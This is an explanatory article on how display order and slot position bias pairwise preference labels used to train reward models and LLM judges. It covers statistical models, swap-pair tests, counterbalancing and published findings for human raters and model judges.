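# Position and order effects in pairwise preference data for training AI

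## What a pairwise preference label records

Pairwise preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person or language model judged better. Developers use them to train AI systems, especially through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, raters compare a language model's outputs, and developers use those choices to train a reward model that scores outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Some projects replace the human raters with a language-model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to pick the better response.

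A pairwise comparison shows one response first and the other second, or one on the left and the other on the right. The place a response gets is its slot. A position effect is a change, caused by the slot alone, in the probability that a response is chosen. An effect that favours the first slot is usually called primacy, and one that favours the second is called recency. How much harm a position effect does, and whether it can be undone afterwards, depends on what the label contains and how training uses it.

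### One label, from prompt to file

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA in enough detail to trace how a single label is made. The prompt comes from a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Two different models from a pool of 17 each write a response. An annotator sees these as Response 1 and Response 2, picks a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), excluding zero, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. The annotator can also choose "neither response is valid".

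Three to five annotators do this independently for each pair. The team drops the pair if any annotator called both responses invalid. Otherwise it takes the three closest scores, drops the pair if they differ by more than two points, and rounds their average to the nearest whole number. Rounding can produce a zero when some annotators slightly prefer one response and some the other, and the team leaves those pairs out of reward-model training.

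The label is a number whose sign shows which slot won. A score of −2 means that slot 1 won, but to know which response that was, someone has to look up which one was in slot 1.

The screens used to collect human preferences differ from project to project. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, participants saw Response A and Response B side by side and chose on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Lambert (2025), in the *Preference Data* chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and notes that few people have studied how small changes to a screen alter what users do. A language-model judge receives the two answers in a prompt template instead. Lambert's book reproduces the template for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn test questions.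 This template puts the answers into slots A and B, and the judge reads text in sequence, so it always reads A first.

Then someone saves the label in a format that training software can read. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation for the open-source training library TRL, describes the usual format for preference data as a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" response. In its example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". This format has no field for the order in which the responses were displayed.

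NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) does this conversion for the dataset above in a few lines. If the score is negative, Response 1 goes into the "chosen" field and Response 2 into "rejected"; if it is positive, they are swapped. If it is zero, the code copies Response 1 into both fields and logs a warning. Such a record has no effect on a reward model, because the difference between the scores the model gives the two identical responses is always zero. The returned record holds the prompt and the two texts, but not the strength of the preference or the original order of the responses.

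With HelpSteer3-Preference, the loss can be repaired because the original files keep Response 1, Response 2 and the signed score. This let Wang and colleagues check for a lean towards one slot. They report a mean score of −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.950, and interpret this as low position bias. The mean for the coding subset is −0.128, a slight lean towards Response 1. They point out that such a lean could come from the annotators or from an uneven placement of strong and weak models across the two slots. By the same reasoning, a mean near zero could result from two leans that offset each other.

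Nobody can run even this check on a dataset that exists only in chosen/rejected form. Outsiders also know little about the labels behind most models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

Lambert stresses that "chosen" means only that a response beat the alternative on the screen. The stored record also doesn't show whether either response was good, and both may have been wrong.

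### From labels to scores

Training needs a number for each response, and the labels supply only wins and losses. Nearly all reward models bridge the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a score r_i and sets the probability that i wins against j to

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing i over j (the logarithm of the ratio of i's probability of winning to j's) equal the difference between their scores, r_i − r_j. Because only differences matter, adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so analysts have to fix a reference point, for instance by setting one item's score to zero. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, surveys the model's uses, from baseball and tennis to soft drinks and the ranking of scientific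 journals.

In a reward model the score is the output of a neural network that reads the prompt and a response. Training looks for the network that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives a sum with one term per label:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose two responses have a current gap r_i − r_j of 0.4, so the model predicts that i will win about 60% of the time. The loss is 0.51 for a label that favours i and 0.91 for a label that favours j. A label for i pushes the gap up and a label for j pushes it down, each in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite result, which is 0.40 for a label that favours i and 0.60 for one that favours j. If 60 of 100 raters choose i, the upward pushes total 60 × 0.40 = 24 and the downward pushes total 40 × 0.60 = 24, so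 the gap doesn't change. The fitted gap is therefore the win rate in the data expressed as a score difference, whatever produced that win rate.

Wang and colleagues trained their conventional reward models with a variant of this loss that gives strong preferences more weight. These models are pointwise, so they score one response at a time, without information about its slot. They were trained on labels from people who saw the responses in slots.

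The formula leaves out the circumstances of the comparison. It assumes that, for a given prompt, one response has a fixed probability of beating the other, and it treats disagreement among raters as noise around that probability. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a label is "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, draws a related objection from economics. It argues that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical case for representing preferences by a single number requires consistent preferences, whereas those in RLHF drift during labelling and depend on context and framing.

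### The frame and the position term

The economics paper *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) gives a notation for this dependence. It adds a frame f to the ordinary choice problem, which is a set A of options. A frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. The pair (A, f) is an extended choice problem, and the chooser's behaviour is a function c(A, f) that may return different options for the same A when f changes. For a preference label, A is the two responses and f is everything about their presentation that could affect the choice without bearing on which is better, most clearly the slot each response appears in.

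A rule that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon fits a rater in a hurry. The rater goes down a list and takes the first option whose value exceeds some threshold, or the last option if none does. With two responses, if only one is good enough, the rater picks it in either order. If both are good enough, the rater picks the first, and if neither is, the second. The same rater therefore shows primacy on easy prompts and recency on hard ones, without preferring either position in itself.

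Salant and Rubinstein also consider an observer who sees the choices and knows that frames affect them, but does not know which frame applied to each choice. Anyone reading a chosen/rejected file is in the same position. Salant and Rubinstein show that, without further assumptions, any pattern in which x is chosen on some occasions and y on others is compatible with choices driven by frames. They also warn against reading such a mixed pattern as indifference. In the threshold example, the chooser may value x well above y and still take whichever comes first.

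To get from this general picture to something measurable, one adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing i over j = r_i − r_j + a·b,

where a = +1 if i is in the first slot and a = −1 if it is in the second. The position term b is the strength of the position effect, positive for primacy and negative for recency. It belongs to a particular rater or judge working with a particular layout, while r_i and r_j belong to the responses.

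Sports statistics has long used a term like b for home advantage. Cattelan describes it as an extra term that varies from one match to the next, depending on who plays at home. Here, the first slot corresponds to the home ground. Choice theory has a similar model. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, give an option x the utility u(x) when it is unframed and u(x) + v(x) when it carries a frame such as a "best-seller" banner. One version of their model turns these utilities into choice probabilities much as Bradley–Terry does. If we treat the first slot as the banner and let v be the same for all options, the result is the formula above with v in place of b. They restrict v to be zero or positive because a banner is meant to make an option more attractive, but b can also be negative because a slot can make a response less likely to be chosen.

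Suppose b is 0.6 for the earlier pair of responses with a gap of 0.4. When i is in the first slot, its log-odds of winning are 1.0 and it wins 73% of the time. When i is in the second slot, its log-odds are −0.2 and it wins 45% of the time, so the order changes which response most labels favor. A team that always put i first and fitted the plain Bradley–Terry model would infer a gap of 1.0, while a team that always put i second would infer −0.2 and rank j higher. With half the labels in each order, i wins 59% of the time and the inferred gap is 0.37. This is slightly below the true gap because mixing the orders averages the win probabilities, not the log-odds.

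A single constant b is a simplification. For the hurried rater above, b would be positive for pairs of good responses and negative for pairs of bad ones, and an average over both might be near zero. Still, a model with a constant b is the simplest one that has separate terms for the responses and their presentation, and an analyst can estimate b along with the scores if the display order was recorded.

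### Slot, session order and length

People use "order effect" loosely, and two other influences on a label are easy to confuse with the slot.

A pairwise preference label can depend on where the comparison falls in a rater's session, because what the rater saw earlier can affect the judgment. This is separate from the order of the two responses within the pair. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear signs of such carry-over in three crowdsourced datasets: a poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one, and annotators could become more or less likely to repeat the label they had just given. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and giving the texts that followed lower subjectivity scores.

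Those are mostly effects on ratings of single items, and they need not carry over to pairs. If a run of bad answers makes a rater generous and raises both scores by the same amount, the difference r_i − r_j does not change. A rater's state would matter if it changed that difference, as when a tired rater stops rewarding thoroughness, or if it changed b, as when a bored rater keeps clicking the left-hand button. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express the first possibility as a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on the rater's state, so that the training data reflect an average over states. In a large dataset, independent fluctuations around a stable preference would then average out, while a persistent shift in one direction would not. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements yet. It would be hard to test on public datasets, which often include timestamps but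 seldom record what a rater had already seen or how long the rater had been working.

Raters also change their minds for no recorded reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that when researchers use a swap pair (the same two responses judged twice, once in each order) to look for position effects, some of the changes between the two judgments would have happened without the swap.

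Length is a different matter, because it is a property of the response. Salant and Rubinstein themselves caution that information relevant to a rational assessment is not a frame, and length often is relevant: a longer answer may contain more, or may waste the reader's time. The algebra shows the practical difference. Split each score into a part that depends on length and a part that does not, r_i = q_i + k·ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the length of response i and k is the weight that raters give to it. With i first the log-odds are r_i − r_j + b, and with i second they are r_i − r_j − b. The average of the two is

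r_i − r_j = (q_i − q_j) + k·(ℓ_i − ℓ_j).

Combining the labels from both slot orders cancels the position term but not the length term, because the longer response is still longer after the swap. Session order is part of the presentation, like the slot, but swapping the slots doesn't change which comparisons the rater has already made. Only changing the sequence of comparisons can vary session order.

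Length can affect a response's score even when responses are scored separately and have no order. One of the pointwise reward models that Wang and colleagues trained ranked the correct response above an incorrect one in 84.6% of cases when both were concise, but in 59.8% when the incorrect one was verbose.

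## Assigning display order and testing for position effects

Swapping two responses changes their positions but not their lengths. A team can use swaps to measure the effect of position and to stop it from favouring any one source of responses. The team has to plan for this before collecting labels, because nobody can reconstruct the display order if the files don't contain it.

Suppose a team compares a new model with an old one, and its script puts the new model's response first in 80% of the pairs. The two models are equally good, and the position term b is 0.6. The new model wins σ(0.6) = 64.6% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 35.4% of the others, so its overall win rate is

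0.8 × 64.6% + 0.2 × 35.4% = 58.7%.

A plain Bradley–Terry fit turns this into a score gap of 0.35 between two models that do not differ. More labels would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer, because the win rate converges to 58.7% as the sample grows. With this b, every 10 percentage points of imbalance raise the win rate by about 3 points.

A fixed order can also invalidate a test of a judge. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models and judges, stores each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. If a test displays them in that order, the right answer is always "A", and a judge that always answers "A" scores 100%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater chooses each answer, does not fix this. When every correct answer is "A", the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance both equal the judge's share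 of "A" verdicts, so kappa is zero for good and bad judges alike. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, a comparison of 21 language-model judges, predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on this benchmark because of its fixed order. They then randomized the order within each pair and got values between 0.616 and 0.898.

### Drawing, balancing and recording the order

Randomization means drawing the display order by chance for each comparison. On average, this leaves the slot with no systematic connection to anything else about the responses, including features that nobody thought to measure, but a small sample can still be unbalanced. If two models meet 20 times, there is about one chance in nine that coin flips will put one of them first at least 14 times, and with b = 0.6 an imbalance of 14 to 6 raises its expected win rate from 50% to 56%. Over 10,000 comparisons,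 chance imbalance shifts the expected win rate by about 0.3 points at most.

Counterbalancing removes the chance imbalance by showing each source equally often in each slot. It is easy to combine with randomization. For 200 comparisons between models X and Y, the team shuffles a list of 100 "X first" and 100 "Y first" entries, then assigns one entry to each comparison.

Display order has to be balanced within each pair of sources. If three models are equally good, but X always precedes Y, Y always precedes Z, and Z always precedes X, each model comes first in half of its comparisons. Yet with b = 0.6, X beats Y 64.6% of the time, and Y beats Z and Z beats X at the same rate, so the raters appear to have circular preferences. When raters judge many pairs each, balancing order within each rater is also worthwhile, because b differs from person to person.

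Balancing the display order makes position effects offset each other in a comparison of the sources, but it does not remove the effect from individual labels. Half of the labels are still biased towards one source and half towards the other.

The next step is to record the order. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for labelling business texts with language models, which calls for randomizing the order of options and storing that order with the output, prompt version and decoding settings. For preference data, a chosen/rejected file needs at least one extra column stating which slot the chosen response occupied. To run all the tests below, a team also needs identifiers for the rater, the two responses and their sources, plus a link between repeated judgments of the same pair.

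Finally, the team should repeat some comparisons with the options in reverse order. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study of human and model evaluators, did this with a random 10% of its pairwise comparisons. In a project with 10,000 comparisons, this would mean 1,000 comparisons labeled in both orders and 11,000 labels in all. The selection should be random, because if the team repeats only the comparisons that looked doubtful, it will find a higher rate of reversals than in the dataset as a whole.

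### The share won by each slot

When display order is randomized, the simplest test is to count how often the first slot won, which requires no repeated comparisons. Without a position effect, the expected share is 50%, and the count among n independent labels has a standard deviation of √n / 2. In 10,000 labels, 5,100 wins for the first slot are two standard deviations above the expected 5,000.

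This is the weakest of the tests because it relies entirely on how the order was assigned. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, encountered this limitation when they studied JEV, a commercial model that returns choices with probabilities instead of text. They asked JEV about pairs of survey answers in both orders, but earlier studies had run other models in only one order. For those models, they could not tell a position effect from a real imbalance between the slots and declined to compare the sizes of the effects.

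*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how easily a response's position can be confused with its source. Two OpenAI models each judged 29 pairs of responses 50 times. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, "A" won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 questions (p = 0.024), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. The trials used a randomized order, but the paper uses "A" both for the response that came first and for the one that GPT-4o-mini itself had written. Yagubyan concedes that a preference for the judge's own model family could explain part of the result. Running 50 trials per question measures the combined effect more precisely but doesn't separate the two preferences.

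The first slot's share of wins also understates the effect when the responses differ a lot in quality. With b = 0.6, the first slot wins 64.6% of comparisons between equally good responses. If the score gap is 3, the better response wins 97.3% of the time when shown first and 91.7% when shown second, and the first slot's share is only 52.8%. Two datasets with the same b can therefore have quite different shares.

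### Swap pairs

A swap pair shows the same two responses in both orders, so the quality difference stays fixed. If the rater must choose, either the same response wins twice or the same slot does. A reversal occurs when the same slot wins twice, and the reversal rate is the share of swap pairs in which this happens. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a study of position effects in 15 language-model judges, uses the complementary measure, position consistency, which is the share of swap pairs in which the same response wins twice.

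A rater's choice can reverse when the order is swapped even if position has no effect, so the reversal rate does not measure the size of the position effect. Suppose a rater ignores position and picks response i over response j 70% of the time in either order, independently each time. The rater picks the first response shown both times if they pick i when i is first and j when j is first, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. They pick the second response both times with the same probability, so their choice reverses 42% of the time.

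What distinguishes noise from a position effect is the split. Let p₁ be the probability that i wins when it comes first, and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second. If the two judgments are independent, first-slot reversals have probability p₁(1 − p₂) and second-slot reversals p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting gives

first-slot reversals − second-slot reversals = p₁ − p₂,

which is exactly how much the first slot adds to i's chance of winning. Noise raises both kinds of reversal equally and drops out of the difference.

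Denney and DiGiuseppe's two studies show that nearly identical reversal rates can occur with quite different average position effects. JEV's winner changed with the order in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. On the scale of its reported probabilities, JEV leaned an average of 3.6 points towards the second statement in the first study, but only 0.3 points towards the first statement in the second study.

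A sign test turns the split into a formal result. Suppose 1,000 swap pairs contain 150 first-slot reversals and 40 second-slot reversals. The other 810 pairs give no evidence about direction, so the test sets them aside. If reversals were just noise, each of the 190 would be equally likely to go either way, with 95 expected on each side and a standard deviation of √190 / 2 = 6.9. The observed 150 is 55 above that:

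z = (150 − 95) / 6.9 ≈ 8.

Such a result would almost never occur by chance. If the 190 reversals had split 95 to 95, the reversal rate would still have been 19%, but with no evidence of an average position effect.

In the same data, the first slot won 810 + 2 × 150 = 1,110 of 2,000 labels, or 55.5%. Testing that share as if the labels were independent gives z ≈ 4.9. The sign test does better because it leaves out the pairs in which one response was simply better, which add noise to the count but no information about the slot's effect.

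Shi and colleagues summarize the split in a measure that they call preference fairness. They weight the number of reversals in each direction by that direction's share of all reversals, subtract, and rescale the result to run from −1 to +1. The formula looks more complicated than it is. With R₁ first-slot and R₂ second-slot reversals, the weighted difference is

R₂ × R₂/(R₁ + R₂) − R₁ × R₁/(R₁ + R₂) = R₂ − R₁.

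If the ends of the scale mean that every pair reversed in the same direction, preference fairness is (R₂ − R₁) divided by the number of swap pairs. Its sign is the opposite of b's, so negative values mean primacy.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | share of swap pairs in which the same slot wins twice | 19% |
| Position consistency | share in which the same response wins twice | 81% |
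| Preference fairness | second-slot minus first-slot reversals, divided by all swap pairs | −0.11 |
| First-slot share | share of all labels won by the first slot | 55.5% |

Norman and colleagues report another version, the distance of the first-slot share from 50%, which is 0.055 here. When there are no ties, this distance is always half the size of preference fairness. It also drops the sign, so a reader can't tell primacy from recency.

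A low reversal rate limits how large the average position effect can be, because the difference between the two kinds of reversal cannot exceed their sum. *PARIKSHA* found that both its human raters and its model judge gave the same verdict in over 90% of flipped duplicates on average. However the reversals were split between the two kinds, the slot cannot have changed a response's average chance of winning in those duplicates by more than about 10 points.

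Real splits can be far more lopsided than 150 to 40. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted reversals on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 1 first-slot reversal and 794 second-slot reversals, and GPT-4o-mini produced 27 and 273. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 38 and 68, which gives z = −2.9. That difference is unlikely to be chance, although *BayesJudge* describes this judge's position dependence as negligible. A z-value grows with the number of swap pairs, so it does not measure the size of the effect.

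The number of swap pairs needed depends on the smallest effect that matters. If 30% of pairs reverse, about 950 swap pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same probability takes nearly 6,000. Repeating a tenth of a 10,000-comparison dataset gives 1,000 swap pairs, which is enough for the 5-point difference but not the 2-point one.

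The sign test also assumes that reversals are independent, but those from human raters often are not. Suppose that 100 of the 150 first-slot reversals came from one person who always clicked on the left. The other raters' reversals would then split 50 to 40, with z ≈ 1, so the team would have one unreliable rater and little sign of a general position effect. It is safer to calculate the difference for each rater separately and see how much it varies.

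### Swap pairs with identical repeats

The sign test measures average bias toward one position, so it can miss position effects that point in opposite directions. For the hurried rater from the previous section, favoring the first response in good pairs and the second in bad pairs could split the reversals evenly between the two positions.

To detect this, the team needs to know how often the verdict changes when nothing else does. It therefore repeats some comparisons in the same order as well as in the swapped one. Two independent judgments in the same order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) if i is first and 2p₂(1 − p₂) if i is second. Subtracting the average of these from the reversal rate leaves

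reversal rate − disagreement between repeats = (p₁ − p₂)².

The excess is a square, so it is never negative and the effects on different pairs cannot cancel. For the rater who picks i 70% of the time, identical repeats also disagree 42% of the time, so the excess is zero. For the pair from the previous section with a score gap of 0.4 and b = 0.6, reversals occur 52% of the time and repeats disagree 44% of the time. The excess is about 0.08, which is the square of 0.28, the difference between p₁ and p₂.

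*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the necessary data. Four judges chose between summaries of 200 Guardian articles in both orders, and the team sent identical requests three times for 50 of the articles. The table covers the version in which judges read the summaries before the article and had to pick a winner. The z-values come from applying the sign test to the published rates for 1,200 swap pairs. They are somewhat too large because each article contributes six pairs.

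| Judge | Verdicts that changed between identical calls | Reversal rate | First-slot reversals | Second-slot reversals | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% | 10.2% | 35.8% | −13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% | 8.4% | 40.2% | −15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% | 7.2% | 25.5% | −11.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% | 11.3% | 12.3% | −0.7 |

For GPT-4o-mini, noise accounts for almost none of the reversals. For GPT-OSS-120b, the sign test detected no overall preference for either position, and well over half of the reversal rate could be noise. But reversals are about 9 percentage points more common than changes between identical calls, which suggests that order affects some of the model's verdicts, in directions that roughly cancel. This result is less certain than those in the other rows because the repeats cover only a quarter of the articles, and the reversal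 rate on those articles varied from 20.7% to 26.0% between passes.

Shi and colleagues measure noise by repetition stability, which is the share of repeats that gave the most common answer, averaged over comparisons. They treat a high value as a precondition for interpreting the other measures, and found values above 0.85 for most of the capable judges. The score expected from random answers depends on the number of repeats. Shi and colleagues used three, so a judge that flips a coin between two options would score 0.75 on average, because at least two of the three answers always match.

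Similar terms can also refer to different measures. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is one minus the share of the most common answer over identical trials, so it measures noise. Norman and colleagues' "position flip rate" is the share of verdicts that change when the order changes. The same judge can have very different values for the two rates.

A judge that always picks the first response is perfectly repeatable, so repeatability doesn't show that a judge is free of position bias. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, which scored 0.992 on agreement with itself across repeated runs, even though one slot's share of its verdicts was 19 points away from an even split. They recommend running both orders and at least three repeats, with response caching turned off because the system may otherwise return a saved answer and make the judge look more stable than it is.

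### The same rater twice, or two different raters

A team can show both orders of a pair to the same rater or split them between two. The main problem with using the same rater is memory. If a fraction m of raters recognize the pair and repeat their earlier choice, the measured difference shrinks from p₁ − p₂ to (1 − m)(p₁ − p₂). With m = 0.3, a real effect of 28 points would look like one of about 20. Separating the two showings by other comparisons or a few days reduces the problem, but people also change their minds for other reasons over a longer gap. Half of the raters should see each order first, so that fatigue or changing standards don't favour one slot.

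Showing the two orders to different people avoids memory effects, but those people may have different tastes. Suppose 70% of raters firmly prefer i, 30% firmly prefer j, and none of them care about the slot. The same person asked twice never produces a reversal, but two people drawn at random produce one 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The reversals still split evenly between the two slots on average, so the sign test still works, but the reversal rate now mostly measures disagreement between people.

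This disagreement makes the estimate less precise. In the example with 150 and 40 reversals, the 11-point difference has a standard error of 1.3 points. If using different raters raised the total reversal rate from 19% to 45% and left the difference unchanged, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the team would need about two and a half times as many swap pairs for the same precision. Using different raters is good enough for estimating the average effect in a large pool. But the same rater has to judge both orders if the team wants to find out which raters choose by slot, or to keep only choices that stay the same after a swap.

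A language-model judge has no memory between separate calls, so the same judge can evaluate each pair in both orders, and the only drawback is the extra calls. Zarei and colleagues needed 2,400 verdicts per judge and prompt layout for 1,200 pairs of summaries, and about 128,000 calls for their full set of protocols. The second order accounted for a little under half of those calls. For a dataset with millions of labels, swapping the order for a random sample of pairs takes far fewer calls and is enough to estimate the average effect, but it does not show which of the remaining labels depend on the order.

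### Ties and graded answers

Many screens and prompts allow ties, which adds two more outcomes. The rater may call a tie in both orders, which is consistent, or in only one. Researchers classify a tie in only one order in different ways. Shi and colleagues count it as a position effect in favour of whichever slot won the other judgment. Zarei and colleagues keep it separate from strict reversals but include it in their total of order disagreements. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, a stable judge's verdict should switch between A and B after the swap, and ties should remain ties. It reports an average "swap error" of 31.4% over eight judges, which combines full reversals with changes to or from a tie.

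These choices can change the conclusion. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries and required GPT-5-mini to pick a winner, 27.1% of its swap pairs were reversals. Adding a tie option cut strict reversals to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs were ties in only one order, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. The same summary won in both orders in 48.2% of pairs, and the remaining 12.6% were ties in both orders. Anyone comparing two judges with different tie options needs all four shares.

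A simple test is to score each verdict +1 if the first slot wins, −1 if the second slot wins and 0 for a tie, then add the two scores in each swap pair. A consistent winner gives zero, as do two ties. A full reversal gives +2 or −2, and a tie in only one order gives +1 or −1. The average across pairs should be close to zero if there is no position effect.

The same sum works for graded labels. On the HelpSteer3-Preference scale, where negative scores mean Response 1 is better, a rater who answers −2 should answer +2 after the swap. If the second answer is +1, the sum is −1, which indicates a slight lean towards the first slot. A test based only on winners would miss this lean because the same response wins both times.

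### Slot or letter

Most prompts for language-model judges call the first response "A" and the second "B", so a judge that favours the first slot makes the same choices as one that favours the letter A. *PARIKSHA* treats the two together, as a bias towards a position or an option name.

To separate the effects of position and letter, suppose the first slot adds b to a response's log-odds and the second subtracts b, while the letter A adds c and B subtracts c. *CalibraEval* (2024), a method for correcting such biases in judges, considers the four combinations of order and letter. Response i can come first as A (b + c), first as B (b − c), second as A (−b + c) or second as B (−b − c).

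Which of these a swap test compares depends on whether the letters stay with the slots or move with the responses. If the first response is always A, the swap takes i from b + c to −b − c, and the test measures the combined effect. That is enough to balance or correct the labels, as long as the team keeps the same layout. If i is still A after moving to second place, the swap takes i from b + c to −b + c. This isolates b, but i keeps the advantage of its letter in both orders, so a preference for the letter A would look like a consistent preference for i. The letters should therefore stay with the slots, unless the team runs all four combinations.

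Running all four is worthwhile when the aim is to repair the prompt, since renaming the options can only help if the letter is causing the bias. The evidence that renaming helps is weak. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) studied multiple-choice questions, where models also favour certain options. When the choices were shuffled together with their letters, the change in bias varied so much between models that the test could not rule out a position effect. Replacing A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order was also inconclusive, because the models' bias still changed unpredictably.

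## Position and order effects in human raters

Only two of the human studies below showed people the same pair of responses in both orders. The others report how often people chose the response in each position, sometimes without controlling which response went where. The preferences they found for one position range from a few percentage points in chat data to a very large gap in a code editor, where position also determined which key a programmer had to press.

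### A lean without random assignment

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Annotators from the data company Scale AI followed much the same procedure. The final labels favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The rest were ties, in which the annotators' scores averaged to zero. Response 2 won 53.3% of the remaining tasks, which numbered about 7,100. That is more than five standard deviations from an even split, so chance doesn't explain it.

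Wang and colleagues suggest the same two causes that came up for HelpSteer3-Preference: stronger models may have been in the second slot, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. Annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. These ratings also favoured Response 2, which scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1.

The annotators gave these ratings while looking at both responses, just before choosing between them, so a recency effect could have raised Response 2's rating as well as its share of wins. The higher rating would be good evidence for the first explanation if it came from people who saw one response at a time.

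Most of the lean toward Response 2 comes from the weakest preferences. Raters called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, a difference that makes up 3.7 of Response 2's 5.1-point overall lead. A small position effect would matter most in close comparisons like these, but slightly better models in the second slot could also produce this pattern. Randomly assigning responses to slots would have made a difference in model quality a very unlikely explanation. Without random assignment, an analyst could still check whether the same model won more often as Response 2 than as Response 1, if the files named the model behind each response.

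If position caused the entire lean toward the second response, appearing second raised a response's chance of winning by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The effect could also be larger if stronger models appeared first more often, because their strength would have offset part of it.

### The same pair in both orders

In *PARIKSHA*, the larger of the two swap studies, people gave the same verdict over 90% of the time on average when a comparison was repeated with the responses swapped. The study compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and placed each model equally often in slots A and B. It repeated 10% of its comparisons, which gave about 1,970 swap pairs, or between 130 and 380 per language. Workers for the Indian data company KARYA read the responses on a smartphone, chose A, B or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Their choices showed no overall lean towards A or B.

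Preference data for training is probably less consistent than these comparisons, which paired every model in a given language with every other. Strong models such as GPT-4o were therefore often paired with models that wrote poorly in that language, and a modest position effect would rarely reverse a rater's choice between them. Developers who collect preferences for training often compare responses of similar quality, and a modest position effect could reverse those choices.

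The tie option also lets raters avoid picking a winner when two responses are close. When raters thought both responses contained made-up content, they picked a winner in only 53% of cases. Two ties count as consistent, so a rater who would have chosen by position if forced to pick may look consistent here.

Finally, each verdict combines the votes of three people. Suppose each rater picks a response 90% of the time when it comes first and 80% when it comes second. A majority of three picks it 97% and 90% of the time, so a 10-point effect shrinks to less than 8 points. In a close pair, the effect grows. If each rater picks a response 55% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, a majority picks it 57.5% and 42.5% of the time, and the 10-point effect becomes 15 points. The consistency of majority verdicts therefore isn't a direct measure of a single rater's consistency,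 which matters because many preference datasets contain only one rater's choice per pair.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the other swap study in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare 750 sampled pairs of answers to 25 questions in both orders. They report an order bias of 0.20 for people and 0.32 for Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, and conclude that people are less biased than model judges on average.

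The 0.20 is the share of swap pairs in which the same slot won both presentations, counting only the slot that did so more often. A rater who flipped a coin would score about 0.25, because each slot would win both presentations in a quarter of the pairs.

Koo and colleagues' design can isolate the effect of position, but the single figure for human raters is not enough to do so. Without the share for the other position, the average effect could be anywhere between 0 and 20 points.

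### The top suggestion in a code editor

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, built an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that shows programmers two possible completions of the code they are writing. The completions come from different language models and appear one above the other, in random order. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to reject both. Each acceptance counts as a vote. In 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, the top completion won 86% of the time.

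Being on top raised a completion's chance of winning by an average of 72 percentage points, which corresponds to a position term b of about 1.8 for two equally good completions. Because the order was random, better models in the top slot can't explain this effect. The scores of the ten models on the leaderboard span only 0.22. That range is too small because the scoring model has no position term, and with b this large, mixing the two orders shrinks small gaps between models to about half their true size. Doubling the range to correct for this gives 0.44, which is still only about a quarter of b.

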